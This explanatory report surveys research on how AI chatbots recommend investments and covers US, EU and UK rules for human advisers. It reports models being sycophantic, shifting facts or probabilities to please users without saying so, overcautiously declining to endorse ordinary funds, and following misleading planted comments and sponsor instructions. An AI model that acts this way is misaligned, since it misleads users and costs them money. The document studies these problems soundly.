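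Newer models still build concentrated portfolios when asked for stocks. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several models and found undiversified portfolios of large companies whose prices had recently risen. A version of ChatGPT held about 20 assets and kept 18–20% of the money in the chip company Nvidia throughout, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern. What models recommend therefore seems to depend more on the type of question than on the model's age. They mostly suggest funds and savings accounts to people who ask how to invest their savings, but give a short list of famous companies to people who ask for stocks.

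### What models favour by default

Models probably recommend these companies largely because they are famous. ThinkAdvisor reports that the companies in the AI portfolios received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm, and Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention is the main driver of the recommendations. Models learn from text, and there is far more text about Apple than about a profitable maker of industrial valves. The portfolios earned no statistically significant return beyond what their investing style would explain.

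Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, measured this on a larger scale with seven older models. They wrote 16,200 prompts that varied the budget, time horizon, risk tolerance and market conditions, and allowed the models to reply only with product names and amounts. Ranked by the money each model allocated, Microsoft was among the top three stocks for all seven models, and Apple was in the top two for six. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus put 32% of its stock money into Apple. GPT-4o named Microsoft in about 83% of its stock answers.

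The researchers summarised this with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model recommends every product equally and close to 1 when a few products get nearly all the recommendations. The average for stocks was 0.95. Some of this concentration is reasonable, because a few giant companies also dominate the stock market, and a fund that holds companies in proportion to their size will have a lot of Apple and Microsoft. But no broad fund has 32% of its money in one company. Telling models to be fair or to think step by step lowered the average index across all products by only about 0.02.

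Models also often recommend AI investments. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their five best options in several areas of life, without mentioning AI. AI appeared in 41% of the investment lists. The researchers don't call this a bias, because nobody knows how often AI belongs on such a list. But in a separate test, changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by 10%, while real salaries for the matched jobs differed by less than 3%. This makes it more likely that the models also recommend AI investments somewhat too often.

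Models recommend crypto much less. All seven models that Zhi and colleagues tested gave it the smallest share when dividing money between types of asset. Only 1.9% of the answers that Choukhmane and colleagues collected mentioned a token such as Bitcoin or Ethereum. These results are reassuring for people who ask a general question about their savings, but they are weak evidence of how a model would answer "which coin will go up most?", because that question assumes the person will buy a coin.

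Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, measured how much risk models take by default. They told three older models to imagine being an individual investor and complete a questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab, 100 times each. GPT-4o averaged a risk score of 25 (moderately aggressive), while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 both scored about 20 (moderate). The scores fell to between 7 and 13 when the researchers described the investor as having below-average wealth, and rose to about 30 when they described above-average wealth.

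These models clearly associate wealth with the ability to take risks, but Cho and colleagues gave them only one fact at a time. In the other experiment, clients also stated how much risk they wanted, and GPT-4o mostly followed that preference, which may explain why income hardly affected its advice. Someone who mentions low savings but not their appetite for risk might therefore get more cautious advice than someone who mentions both.

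### What concentration can cost

The PHLX semiconductor index fell by about a quarter in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Someone with $10,000 in stocks, including 20% in one chip company that fell as much as the index, would have lost about $500 on that company. If they had instead held the $10,000 in a fund with 5% in the same company, they would have lost about $125 on it.

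The rest of an AI-recommended portfolio might not have helped much, because owning twenty companies provides less protection when the same news moves most of them. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index was about 12% below its October record on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). If the other $8,000 was in large technology companies that fell by 12%, the investor would have lost another $960, or $1,460 in total.

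The same concentration had paid off while technology stocks were rising, so one bad autumn doesn't prove the recommendations were wrong. Over the 18 months from July 2023 that Winder and colleagues studied, the ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios did about as well as the world fund after adjusting for volatility. The researchers attributed this to the technology boom and warned that such portfolios could suffer large losses if it ended. A user who checked either chatbot's past picks at the end of that period would have seen good returns and little sign of the risk.

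### When many people get the same answer

Human advisers have favourites too, but each advises a limited number of clients. In September 2026, one provider accounted for 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, according to figures that Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, used to simulate a market in which AI agents invest on behalf of clients. Kohli estimated how many independent investors these clients really amount to:

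effective number = 1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in advice that comes from the client's own situation, and Kohli sets it at 0.4. ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all providers, set at 0.48. H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, the same calculation as FC, and comes to 0.66. The result is about 2.0, so the combined demand of millions of clients would swing about as much as that of two people deciding independently. Even if the clients were spread over countless providers, the number would rise only to 3.5, because different models also tend to give similar advice.

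Models may agree with each other more as they improve. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models trade in 64 scenarios and compared the part of each trade that didn't simply correct a wrong price. This part was more similar between more capable models, whether or not they came from the same developer.

In Kohli's simulation, shared opinions mostly crowded clients into the same securities and didn't crash the whole market. The large market-wide falls came from automatic rules that made many agents sell at once. A chatbot that only answers questions has no such rules, so the main danger is to people who buy a small stock or token after many others have received the same tip. As the earlier example of 25 buyers showed, the last to buy can pay several times as much as the first.

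All this comes from simulations, and other experiments point the other way. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the research, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. It also notes that nobody has established which behaviour dominates in live markets. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) points to early evidence that AI can make ordinary investors' trades better informed. If so, some of the crowding would be people moving towards sensible investments. Crowding into a broad index fund is much less worrying than crowding into a memecoin, even if far more people do it.

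### When someone pays for the recommendation

Chatbots often name particular companies' products without being asked. Vereckey reports that Vanguard funds appeared in 7% of the answers Choukhmane and colleagues collected and iShares funds in 3.4%, although fewer than 0.4% of the prompts mentioned either company. Tim de Silva, one of the researchers, considers such recommendations reasonable but sees a potential conflict of interest, because AI developers may have an incentive to get people to buy certain products (interview in Blumberg (2026), *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*). The study contains no evidence that Vanguard paid for its mentions, and the large amount people write about its funds would be enough to explain them.

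OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), and extended them to 31 European markets in August, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft say that sponsored content doesn't influence their chatbots' own answers. But *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that users can overlook sponsored recommendations inside a chatbot's reply even when they are labeled.

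The clearest evidence that models would go along with a sponsor comes from air travel. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which the operator's instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight. Few people would think to add a request to their prompt to prevent this, but the paper's own tests found that a short one could largely do so. The best of four such requests eliminated sponsored recommendations in two OpenAI models and made them 47 times rarer on average in ten open-source models.

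The extra cost of a sponsored fund is harder to spot than that of a flight at twice the price, because the fund's fees come out of the returns. If $10,000 grows at 6% a year for 30 years, it becomes about $57,400. With an extra fee of half a percentage point a year, it becomes about $49,800. The recommendation would look sensible, but the investor would end up with about $7,600 less and might never find out.

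### Planted content that promotes a token

A promoter can influence a chatbot's answers without paying its developer. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, so a promoter who owns a token could publish articles and posts that praise it and hope that a chatbot repeats them. If enough users buy, the price rises and the promoter can sell to them. Promoters have long done this with newsletters and social media, but a chatbot may present the same claims in a neutral tone that hides where they came from.

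Experiments with stocks suggest that models are vulnerable to this. The survey of trading agents cites research in which models copied the analyst ratings in their context. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues showed AI traders the true value of an asset along with eight comments claiming that this value was 25–30% too high. Every order pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's orders and 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's did so when the comments were misleading. When all the traders were AI models, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline market. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, as a planted web page could, so the experiment partly measured how readily models follow instructions in the text they read.

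Genuine enthusiasm can have a similar effect. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-assisted posts on WallStreetBets, a forum for speculative traders, tended to appear after surges in buying and before heavier trading and larger price swings. On Seeking Alpha, a site for investment analysis, the tone of AI-assisted posts predicted later returns. A chatbot that searches for opinions about an investment could find either kind of post.

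Small tokens are the easiest targets for promoters. A model can check a promoter's claims about a listed company against the accounts the company has to publish, but a new memecoin has no accounts, and its promoters may have written almost everything available about it.

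## Do models agree with users who already expect a price to rise?

Like promoters, users can slant a chatbot's answer, though often without meaning to. Someone who writes "I'm convinced this coin is about to triple, should I put in my $2,000?" is asking for a judgement and also showing which one they would like to hear. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when doing so makes its answer less accurate or works against the user's interests. It looks much more serious in some financial experiments than in others. In one, no model initially endorsed a fraud, however keen the investor was, while in another, models got most questions wrong after reading a short note about the user.

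### Why training rewards agreement

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a model to predict text. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will choose. They then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

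If the people comparing answers slightly favour those that match a user's opinions, the chatbot learns to give such answers. *PARROT* (2025), which introduces a test for sycophancy, summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6%, and further training against the reward model amplified this small advantage.

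Investment questions probably strengthen a model's tendency to agree with the user. A rater can check a sum immediately, but nobody will know for months whether a stock was a good buy. Until then, an answer that confidently supports the user's plan can look at least as good as one that questions it. *High-Stakes Personalization* (2026) cites an experiment by Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues in which people preferred AI financial advisers with extroverted personalities even when their advice was worse.

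The best evidence that models tend to agree with users comes from questions about personal conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 11 models with professional columnists' advice and popular replies on Reddit. The models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated agreeable answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated agreeable and less agreeable chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*.

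But people don't want unlimited agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 US adults discuss economic decisions with two kinds of chatbot. One behaved much like ordinary consumer products, and the other had instructions to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. Participants found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues had compared an ordinary level of agreement with a lower one, so both results can be true if people like roughly the amount they get now. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time. Developers may have little commercial reason to make their chatbots either more or less sycophantic.

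### Four ways to agree

A test for one form of agreement can easily miss the others. Suppose a user is sure that a company's share price will double within a year. The chance of that is about 9% for the single stock with 60% volatility in the earlier example.

| Form of agreement | Independent answer | Sycophantic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a fact | "Sales grew by 4% last year." | "You're right, sales grew by 14%." |
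| Raising a probability | "The chance of doubling is about 9%." | "There's a 40% chance it will double." |
| Leaving out risks | Describes the new product and the debt due in March | Describes only the new product |
| Praising the reasoning | "Your argument assumes no competitor will cut prices." | "You've clearly done your homework." |

A changed fact is the easiest to catch, because the user can check it against the company's accounts. An inflated probability is harder to catch. If a model gives a stock a 40% chance of doubling and it doesn't double, the estimate could still have been right. An answer that leaves out risks may contain only true statements. Praise can make users surer of their plan without changing how the model describes the investment. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people became more certain of their attitudes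 and rated themselves as more intelligent after talking to agreeable models.

### Replies to investors' posts

In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025) compared AI and human replies to the same investors. They collected 15,206 WallStreetBets posts that each made a case about one company's stock, and had a small chatbot model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, write replies. The same model then read each post, alone and with a reply, and estimated the probability that the stock would rise in the short run. The average estimate was 0.63 for the post alone. Adding an AI reply left it about the same, at 0.66, while adding a human reply lowered it considerably, to 0.40.

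The researchers interpret this difference from human replies as general optimism about stocks rather than sycophancy, which it resembles. The AI replies were more optimistic than the human ones by almost the same margin for pessimistic posts (0.27) as for optimistic posts (0.26). If the models were only agreeing with users more than people do, their replies to pessimistic posts would have been more pessimistic than the human ones.

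The researchers then repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 2,000 posts, and its replies suggest both general optimism and agreement with the user. They were more optimistic than human replies by 0.56 on optimistic posts but by only 0.17 on pessimistic ones. If the two effects add together, general optimism accounts for about 0.37, and agreement adds about 0.20 on optimistic posts and subtracts the same amount on pessimistic ones. This split is rough, partly because GPT-4o mini scored its own replies and partly because people may argue harder with optimists.

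Balasubramaniam and colleagues describe how optimism and agreement combine with a formula:

m = [(1 − τ)p₀ + τr − γ/2] / (1 − γ)

Suppose, with invented values, that a model's default expectation of a rise (p₀) is 0.7, the weight it gives to the user's opinion (τ) is 0.5, and its tendency to sound decisive (γ) is 0.2. If the user puts the chance of a rise (r) at 80%, the reply implies a chance (m) of 81%. If the user puts it at 30%, the reply implies 50%. The reply closely matches the first user's view but is much more optimistic than the second's. A user who already expects a rise therefore can't tell from a single reply whether the model is agreeing with them or is optimistic with everyone.

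The second stage of training seems to contribute. The chatbot version of Mistral wrote more optimistic replies than a version without that stage, and used words such as "clearly" and "definitely" three times as often. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from human ratings, because the chatbot version also differed in other ways, including the format of its prompts.

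### Are human replies the right comparison?

Human replies on WallStreetBets are a questionable standard because people choose which posts to answer, and those who think an idea is foolish may be the most eager to reply. The finding that human replies lowered the mood also depends on which model scores them. When the judge was the version of Mistral without chatbot training, human replies raised the estimated probability by 0.065. AI replies still raised it more, but the gap was only 0.11.

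It is unclear whether the human or AI replies were closer to the truth. Over a few days, a stock is roughly as likely to fall as to rise, so if the scores were real probabilities, the human figure of 0.40 would be somewhat too low and the AI figure of 0.66 somewhat too high. But nobody has checked whether stocks with a score of 0.66 rise 66% of the time. The researchers found that the scores of posts with AI replies were related to the next day's returns. However, they matched about 83% of posts to returns from the same day, when investors may have been writing about a price move that had already begun. The relationship was weak for small companies and for posts matched to later returns.

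The task also differed from giving advice, because Mistral was instructed to write a natural reply as a forum participant, in a short paragraph. A chatbot answering somebody who wants to invest $2,000 might be more careful. A test could avoid relying on human replies by giving a model the same facts from users with opposite opinions and comparing its answers.

### Disputed facts and stated preferences

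*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models gave in to pressure on factual questions that they could answer correctly from company filings. In some tests, the user told the model its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked it to try again. In others, the user also suggested a specific wrong answer. In the rest, the user didn't argue, but the model received a note about the user's beliefs or past work that conflicted with the correct answer. The table shows the average share of correct answers across the eight models.

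| Pressure from the user | Filings provided | Model has to find the information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 52% |
| Says the answer is wrong | 77% | 44% |
| Suggests a wrong answer | 71% | 37% |
| Has a preference that conflicts with the answer | 40% | 32% |

The researchers describe the drop in accuracy when users argue as low to modest, which fits OpenAI's models best. When the filings were provided and the user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-5.2 got 87% right, the same as without pressure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 87% to 45%. When models had to find the information themselves, a suggested wrong answer lowered accuracy almost as much on average as a conflicting preference.

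User preferences lowered scores more when the filings were available. GPT-5.2 fell to 49% and Gemini 3 Pro to 24%. Notes on harmless matters, such as how the user likes numbers formatted, left the average at 83%, so the extra text didn't cause the drops. Each model also failed to acknowledge the conflicting note's influence in more than half of its wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception on the harder task, where its score stayed at about 65%.

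Some of these failures aren't sycophancy. According to one note, the user's team had a simpler formula for measuring how long Amazon takes to pay its suppliers. A model that adopts the team's formula may just be doing what its user wants, although it should say so. Another note was about the growth of Palantir, a software company. It described an analyst who had complained about AI assistants that calculated a figure above 18% and who could reject AI tools for the whole team. A model that lowers its growth figure in response has changed a fact to please someone.

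These were questions about the past, and a user's hopes may matter more when there is no correct answer to look up. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had 12 models read passages from 3,575 filings by large US companies. Each model gave a neutral score from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) and a separate score tailored to an investor. The neutral score should have stayed the same for every investor, but it moved by an average of 0.20 when the researchers told a model to act as a particular type of investor, such as a short seller or a growth investor. Most of this effect remained when the models read the same passages in every role, so the effect came mainly from how they interpreted the evidence.

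Describing the user as that type of investor had a smaller effect than giving the model the matching role. In the strongest case, it typically moved the neutral score 73% less. A profile that says "the user wants growth" doesn't specify a wrong answer, so this result is compatible with the large losses in *The Price of Agreement*. A user who tells a chatbot that their favourite coin will triple is making a much more specific claim, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations could carry that prediction into a new one.

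### When the model already has a view

A keen user may also be talking to a model that already favours the investment. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large US stocks. Every argument predicted a price change of 5%. The models had to choose one side, and the researchers repeated each choice ten times to calculate a score:

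score = (buy decisions − sell decisions) / all decisions

A model with no preference would score about 0. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.92 for technology stocks, which means it chose to buy about 96% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored only 0.13 for technology and had negative scores for several other industries. All six models were more inclined to buy the largest companies than smaller ones.

Lee and colleagues then strengthened the case against each model's preference. When they supplied only opposing arguments, the models changed their decisions nearly every time. When they added even a few supporting arguments, the models changed their decisions much less often, although the opposing arguments still outnumbered the supporting ones. In another test, both sides had the same number of arguments, but the opposing ones predicted a price change three times as large. Most models changed their decisions less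 than 60% of the time in that test.

This experiment suggests what might happen when a user presents only one side, though it doesn't measure sycophancy directly because no user expressed an opinion. Someone who pastes in five reasons why a stock will rise, and none why it might fall, could persuade even a model that would otherwise lean toward selling. If the model already favors the stock, the user's reasons could make it more likely to dismiss stronger evidence from elsewhere. The six models tested are now fairly old, and a newer one might detect that the evidence was one-sided.

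### How models respond to fraud

Models are much less accommodating when an investment is clearly a fraud. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, tested seven models on 12 investments. Three were ordinary funds, three were risky but legitimate, and six had strong signs of fraud, such as claimed returns of 40% a year with no losing months. The investor either asked for an honest assessment or said they were already "fairly keen", then pressed their case in two further messages, for example by saying a friend had done well from something similar. For comparison, 1,201 US adults took the role of adviser.

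No model endorsed a fraudulent investment in its first answer, while 13–14% of the human advisers did. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' warnings averaged 4.57 for neutral investors and 4.64 for keen ones. The models switched from not endorsing a scheme to endorsing it in only 9 of 3,350 later replies.

However, warnings sometimes weakened under pressure. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.33 points after the second message. In one conversation, it dropped its warning and gave the investor a checklist for going ahead. Warnings from Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o weakened by less than a point, while those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became stronger. An investor who gets a checklist in place of a warning may feel encouraged, even though the model never recommended the investment.

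The zero may not be exact. Every opening message included a question about the main risks or red flags, which many real users wouldn't ask. GPT-4o also decided which answers counted as endorsements. In a sample of 250 answers, Claude counted 20% as endorsements, while GPT-4o had counted 3.2%. Their ratings of how strongly the answers warned against the fraudulent schemes matched closely, so that result is more reliable. The human advisers were members of the public, and professionals might have done better.

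### Are lawful bets different?

These findings would be consistent if models resisted clear fraud but agreed with users about lawful, uncertain bets. Powdthavee suggests that safety training may override the tendency to please users when the signs of fraud are obvious. A model can't use a safety rule to estimate how likely a real company's shares are to double, so the user's opinion could have more influence on its answer.

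The fraud study only partly supports this explanation. The models' first warnings were weaker when the signs of fraud were subtler. For the risky but legitimate investments, Gemini 2.5 Flash's warnings averaged 1.93, compared with 3.60 for Claude. But models endorsed those investments 0.5% of the time, compared with 41.1% for people. Pressure also didn't clearly weaken warnings more when a fraud was harder to recognise. If anything, the models were too cautious, since they endorsed the ordinary funds in only 44% of cases.

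The results on pressure cover only the fraudulent schemes. The legitimate risky investments were a lending platform, a property trust with heavy borrowing and a fund of high-risk corporate bonds. None of them resembles a memecoin that someone hopes will rise tenfold.

A model could also lean toward the user's view without switching from "no" to "yes". *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared models' recommendations when the same odds were described as gains and as losses. The recommendation differed in 32% of 6,644 comparisons, and 98% of those changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common change was between "uncertain" when the prompt described gains and "no" when it described losses. Someone who hopes for a large profit will probably describe a bet in terms of gains, so a model may tell them it could go either way but tell a more worried person not to take it. A test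 that counted only switches between "yes" and "no" would miss this difference.

Models plausibly yield to optimistic users on speculative picks, but existing studies don't establish how often or by how much. *The Price of Agreement* tests recent models on past facts, while the WallStreetBets study covers expected prices but uses old models writing forum comments. The missing experiment would use real stocks and tokens, keep the facts the same and change only what the user expects. It would record the probabilities that current models state and the risks they mention over several messages.

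### Does agreement change what people do?

A sycophantic answer can still improve a decision if it contains useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann studied 30 decisions, including how to divide money between a savings account and a fund, and how to forecast the US stock market. Before each chat with a chatbot, they asked participants which way they were leaning. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning. Yet the chats brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who didn't chat. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

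The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot. This may be because people expect some flattery and allow for it. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less, which fits this explanation.

The result is encouraging, but it may not apply to somebody who has followed a coin for months. Participants had only just learned about each decision, the chats lasted about three minutes, and most of the sums were small. The effect was also at least marginally significant in only 10 of the 30 decisions. Moving somewhat closer to a sceptic may not be enough either. If the person with $2,000 and a credit-card debt puts $1,700 into the coin, they could still miss the rent.

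### What reduces sycophancy

Simple instructions help a little. Telling Mistral that it was a professional investor narrowed the gap between its replies and human replies by 14% or 27%, depending on which model did the scoring. According to Stanford, Cheng's team found that a model became more critical when they told it to begin its answer with "wait a minute".

Removing the user's opinion before the model sees it works better than labelling it as unreliable. Zhao and colleagues had a second model filter out biased preferences, which raised the average share of correct answers from about 40% to 65% when the filings were provided, still well below the 84% the models achieved without pressure. Labelling the preferences as unreliable raised the average to 53%. Training a smaller model on examples with misleading preferences raised its accuracy only from 36% to 38%. In *Same Probabilities, Different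 Advice*, rewriting the odds in a standard form cut the share of changed recommendations from 34% to 7%.

A filter could remove information an adviser needs, such as that a user has debts or can't afford a loss. Asaad and colleagues' separate scores offer a way to avoid this, since the model can assess the investment first and then consider whether it suits the user. However, an average of about 19% of the user's influence remained in the neutral score, ranging from 5% to 37% across the 12 models.

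Companies that build products on these models can also make the problem worse through the instructions they give them. When Powdthavee told models to be encouraging and match the user's enthusiasm, the models still warned about every fraud, but their warnings were 0.44 points weaker.

Users can get a more critical answer by changing the question. In the fraud study, the models' warnings became stronger when investors used their last message to ask whether there was any specific reason not to go ahead. The warnings became weaker when investors instead said they felt strongly about the opportunity and asked what it would take for the model to support them.

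## What would a human adviser owe someone who asked for a pick?

A client's enthusiasm doesn't change a professional adviser's duties. Suppose a 30-year-old whose only reserve is $8,000 in savings wants to put all of it into a memecoin. Most advisers would try to talk the client out of it, but what the law requires depends on the kind of adviser.

In the US, investment advisers charge for advice and owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the client's best interest. Brokers, who mainly buy and sell investments for customers, must also act in a customer's best interest when they recommend something, but their obligations are narrower and mostly limited to the recommendation itself.

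### The fiduciary duty of investment advisers

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does not spell out this duty. Much of the duty's meaning comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc., et al* (1963). The firm in the case sold a monthly stock newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers for $18 a year. Six times in 1960, it bought shares in a company, recommended them as a long-term investment, and sold its own shares at a profit when the price rose over the next few days. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sued to make the firm disclose such trades to its subscribers.

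Lower courts sided with the firm because the SEC hadn't shown that the firm meant to harm subscribers or that any had lost money. The Supreme Court ruled that the SEC didn't have to show either. An adviser who profits when clients buy may recommend a stock for that reason without realising it, so clients need to know about the adviser's stake even if the advice is sincere.

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides the fiduciary duty into care and loyalty. Under the duty of care, an adviser must ask ordinary clients about their finances, goals, investing experience and financial knowledge. The adviser must also research an investment well enough to avoid relying on false or incomplete information. An adviser should recommend risky investments only to clients who "can and are willing to tolerate the risks" and who might gain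 enough to justify them, and should give extra scrutiny to penny stocks and other thinly traded securities.

The duty of loyalty requires advisers to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. But consent doesn't make a bad recommendation acceptable, so an adviser who discloses owning a memecoin still may not recommend it to a client who can't afford to lose the money.

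Advisers and clients can agree on a narrow job, such as a single financial plan, but they can't waive the adviser's fiduciary duty. According to the SEC, a contract that says the adviser won't act as a fiduciary is inconsistent with the Investment Advisers Act. The same duty applies to robo-advisers, automated services that typically build a portfolio from a client's answers to a questionnaire.

### The rules for brokers

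Since June 2020, brokers who advise people on their personal investments have had to follow Regulation Best Interest. The current text is in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), under *Regulation best interest*. Brokers must disclose their fees and conflicts in writing. They must also understand the investment and have good reason to believe that it is in the particular customer's best interest. Their firms must manage conflicts, including by ending short-term sales contests for particular securities, and keep policies for complying with the whole regulation.

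According to the SEC's *Staff Bulletin*, this standard and the fiduciary duty draw on the same key principles. They differ mainly in how long they last. An investment adviser with an ongoing relationship must keep checking whether the advice still suits the client, while a broker normally has no duty to monitor an account after making a recommendation. The SEC also expects brokers to consider reasonable alternatives their firm offers.

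An older standard, set out in FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, no longer applies where Regulation Best Interest does. It still covers a broker who recommends a stock to a small company or a charity, for example. It has three tests:

- **Reasonable basis:** The broker must research the investment and have good reason to believe that it suits at least some investors. A broker who doesn't understand it breaks the rule even if it does suit some people, according to FINRA.
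- **Customer-specific:** The investment must suit this customer, given their finances, goals, experience, time horizon and risk tolerance.
- **Quantitative:** A series of trades must not be excessive, even if each one looks sensible alone. Suppose a broker recommends 20 trades a year in an $8,000 account, at a cost of $80 each. The costs come to $1,600, so the investments have to gain 20% just for the customer to break even.

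Rule 2111 also bars brokers from recommending a purchase unless they have good reason to think the customer can afford it. A disclaimer doesn't exempt them from any of these duties, because a broker who says "this isn't financial advice, but buy this stock" has still made a recommendation.

### EU and UK rules

In the EU and the UK, the test depends mainly on whether the firm gives advice. Under the EU's MiFID II directive, and British rules that grew out of it, a firm that gives personal investment advice must assess suitability by asking about the client's knowledge and experience, goals, risk tolerance and finances, including how much they can afford to lose. A firm that sells a complex product without advice applies a lighter appropriateness test, which checks only whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If the client fails, the firm must warn them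 but can generally still make the sale. For simpler products, such as most listed shares, a firm can skip this test when the client comes to it with an order. The person with $8,000 might well pass the appropriateness test, because they may know exactly how memecoins work, but they would fail the suitability assessment because they can't afford the loss. Most tokens fall outside MiFID II, but the EU's crypto law, MiCA, requires firms that advise on tokens to assess suitability in a similar way.

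### What an adviser would ask and disclose

An adviser would ask the 30-year-old about their income, job security, debts and monthly costs, when they might need the money, whether they have invested before, and where they heard about the coin. If they spend $2,000 a month, their savings would cover four months without work. If they put all their savings into the coin and it fell by 80%, they would have $1,600 left, which is less than one month's costs.

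FINRA warns that some people with long time horizons still can't take big risks. A 30-year-old saving for retirement can usually wait for a broad fund to recover, but this client could lose their job next month. They may say they are comfortable with losing everything, but FINRA defines risk tolerance as the ability to lose money as well as the willingness.

The adviser would also have to research the coin. The lognormal model from the earlier single-stock example gives a rough idea of the odds. With 100% volatility and a generous average return of 8% a year, the client has about a 39% chance of having lost more than half the money after one year and about a 0.3% chance of having made ten times their money. It would be very hard to justify risking someone's only savings for that potential gain.

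Before recommending anything, the adviser would have to disclose their fees, any holding in the coin and any payment from its promoters. The table shows how an investment adviser could breach their fiduciary duty to this client.

| What the adviser does | Duty breached |
|---|---|
| Recommends the coin without asking about other savings | Care, because they didn't find out enough about the client |
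| Recommends it after learning that the $8,000 is the only reserve | Care, because the coin is unsuitable |
| Relies on the promoter's website | Care, because they didn't investigate the coin |
| Owns the coin and keeps this secret | Loyalty |
| Discloses the holding, gets the client's consent and recommends putting in all $8,000 | Care, because consent doesn't make the coin suitable |

### Why a memecoin may escape the broker rules

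A broker who recommended the same coin might not break either of the broker rules, because both cover securities, the legal category that includes stocks and bonds. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, from February 2025, says that a typical memecoin is not a security and that federal securities laws don't protect its buyers. This staff opinion has no legal force, and it doesn't cover products labeled as memecoins to evade the law.

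If the staff are right, whether the rules apply depends on where the client keeps the $8,000. If it is in a bank account, Regulation Best Interest and Rule 2111 don't cover a broker's suggestion to buy the coin. If it is in a stock fund and the broker suggests selling the fund to buy the coin, the rules apply because the advice includes selling a security. If the client has already chosen the coin and asks only which fund to sell, the rules cover the broker's answer but not the decision to buy the coin.

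The client would probably have more protection with an investment adviser, whose fiduciary duty applies to the whole relationship. The SEC also cites legal commentary that the Act's fraud provisions have covered wrongdoing that didn't specifically involve securities. Regulators knew that crypto was risky for ordinary investors well before the memecoin statement. *SEC Staff Caution Advisers On Risky Investment Products* (Jarvis, 2023) reported that SEC staff had told brokers and advisers to take extra care when deciding whether products such as crypto assets were in a customer's best interest. Someone who asks a broker about a large listed company may therefore have more legal protection than someone who asks about a much riskier memecoin.

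### If the client insists

A client can ignore a broker's advice. Suppose the 30-year-old instead wants a penny stock, which is clearly a security, and the broker advises against it. Regulation Best Interest doesn't require the broker to refuse the order, and it doesn't apply to trades that customers decide on for themselves, according to the SEC. The broker could therefore warn the client, keep a record of the warning and buy the shares. The firm might still have its own policy against such orders, but the client could place it elsewhere.

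A broker who says "If you must gamble, this one is better" could turn a trade the client had chosen alone into one the broker recommended. The SEC has no fixed definition of a recommendation, but it considers whether a message sounds like a call to act and would reasonably influence someone to trade a particular security. A message is more likely to count as a recommendation the more closely it is tailored to one customer.

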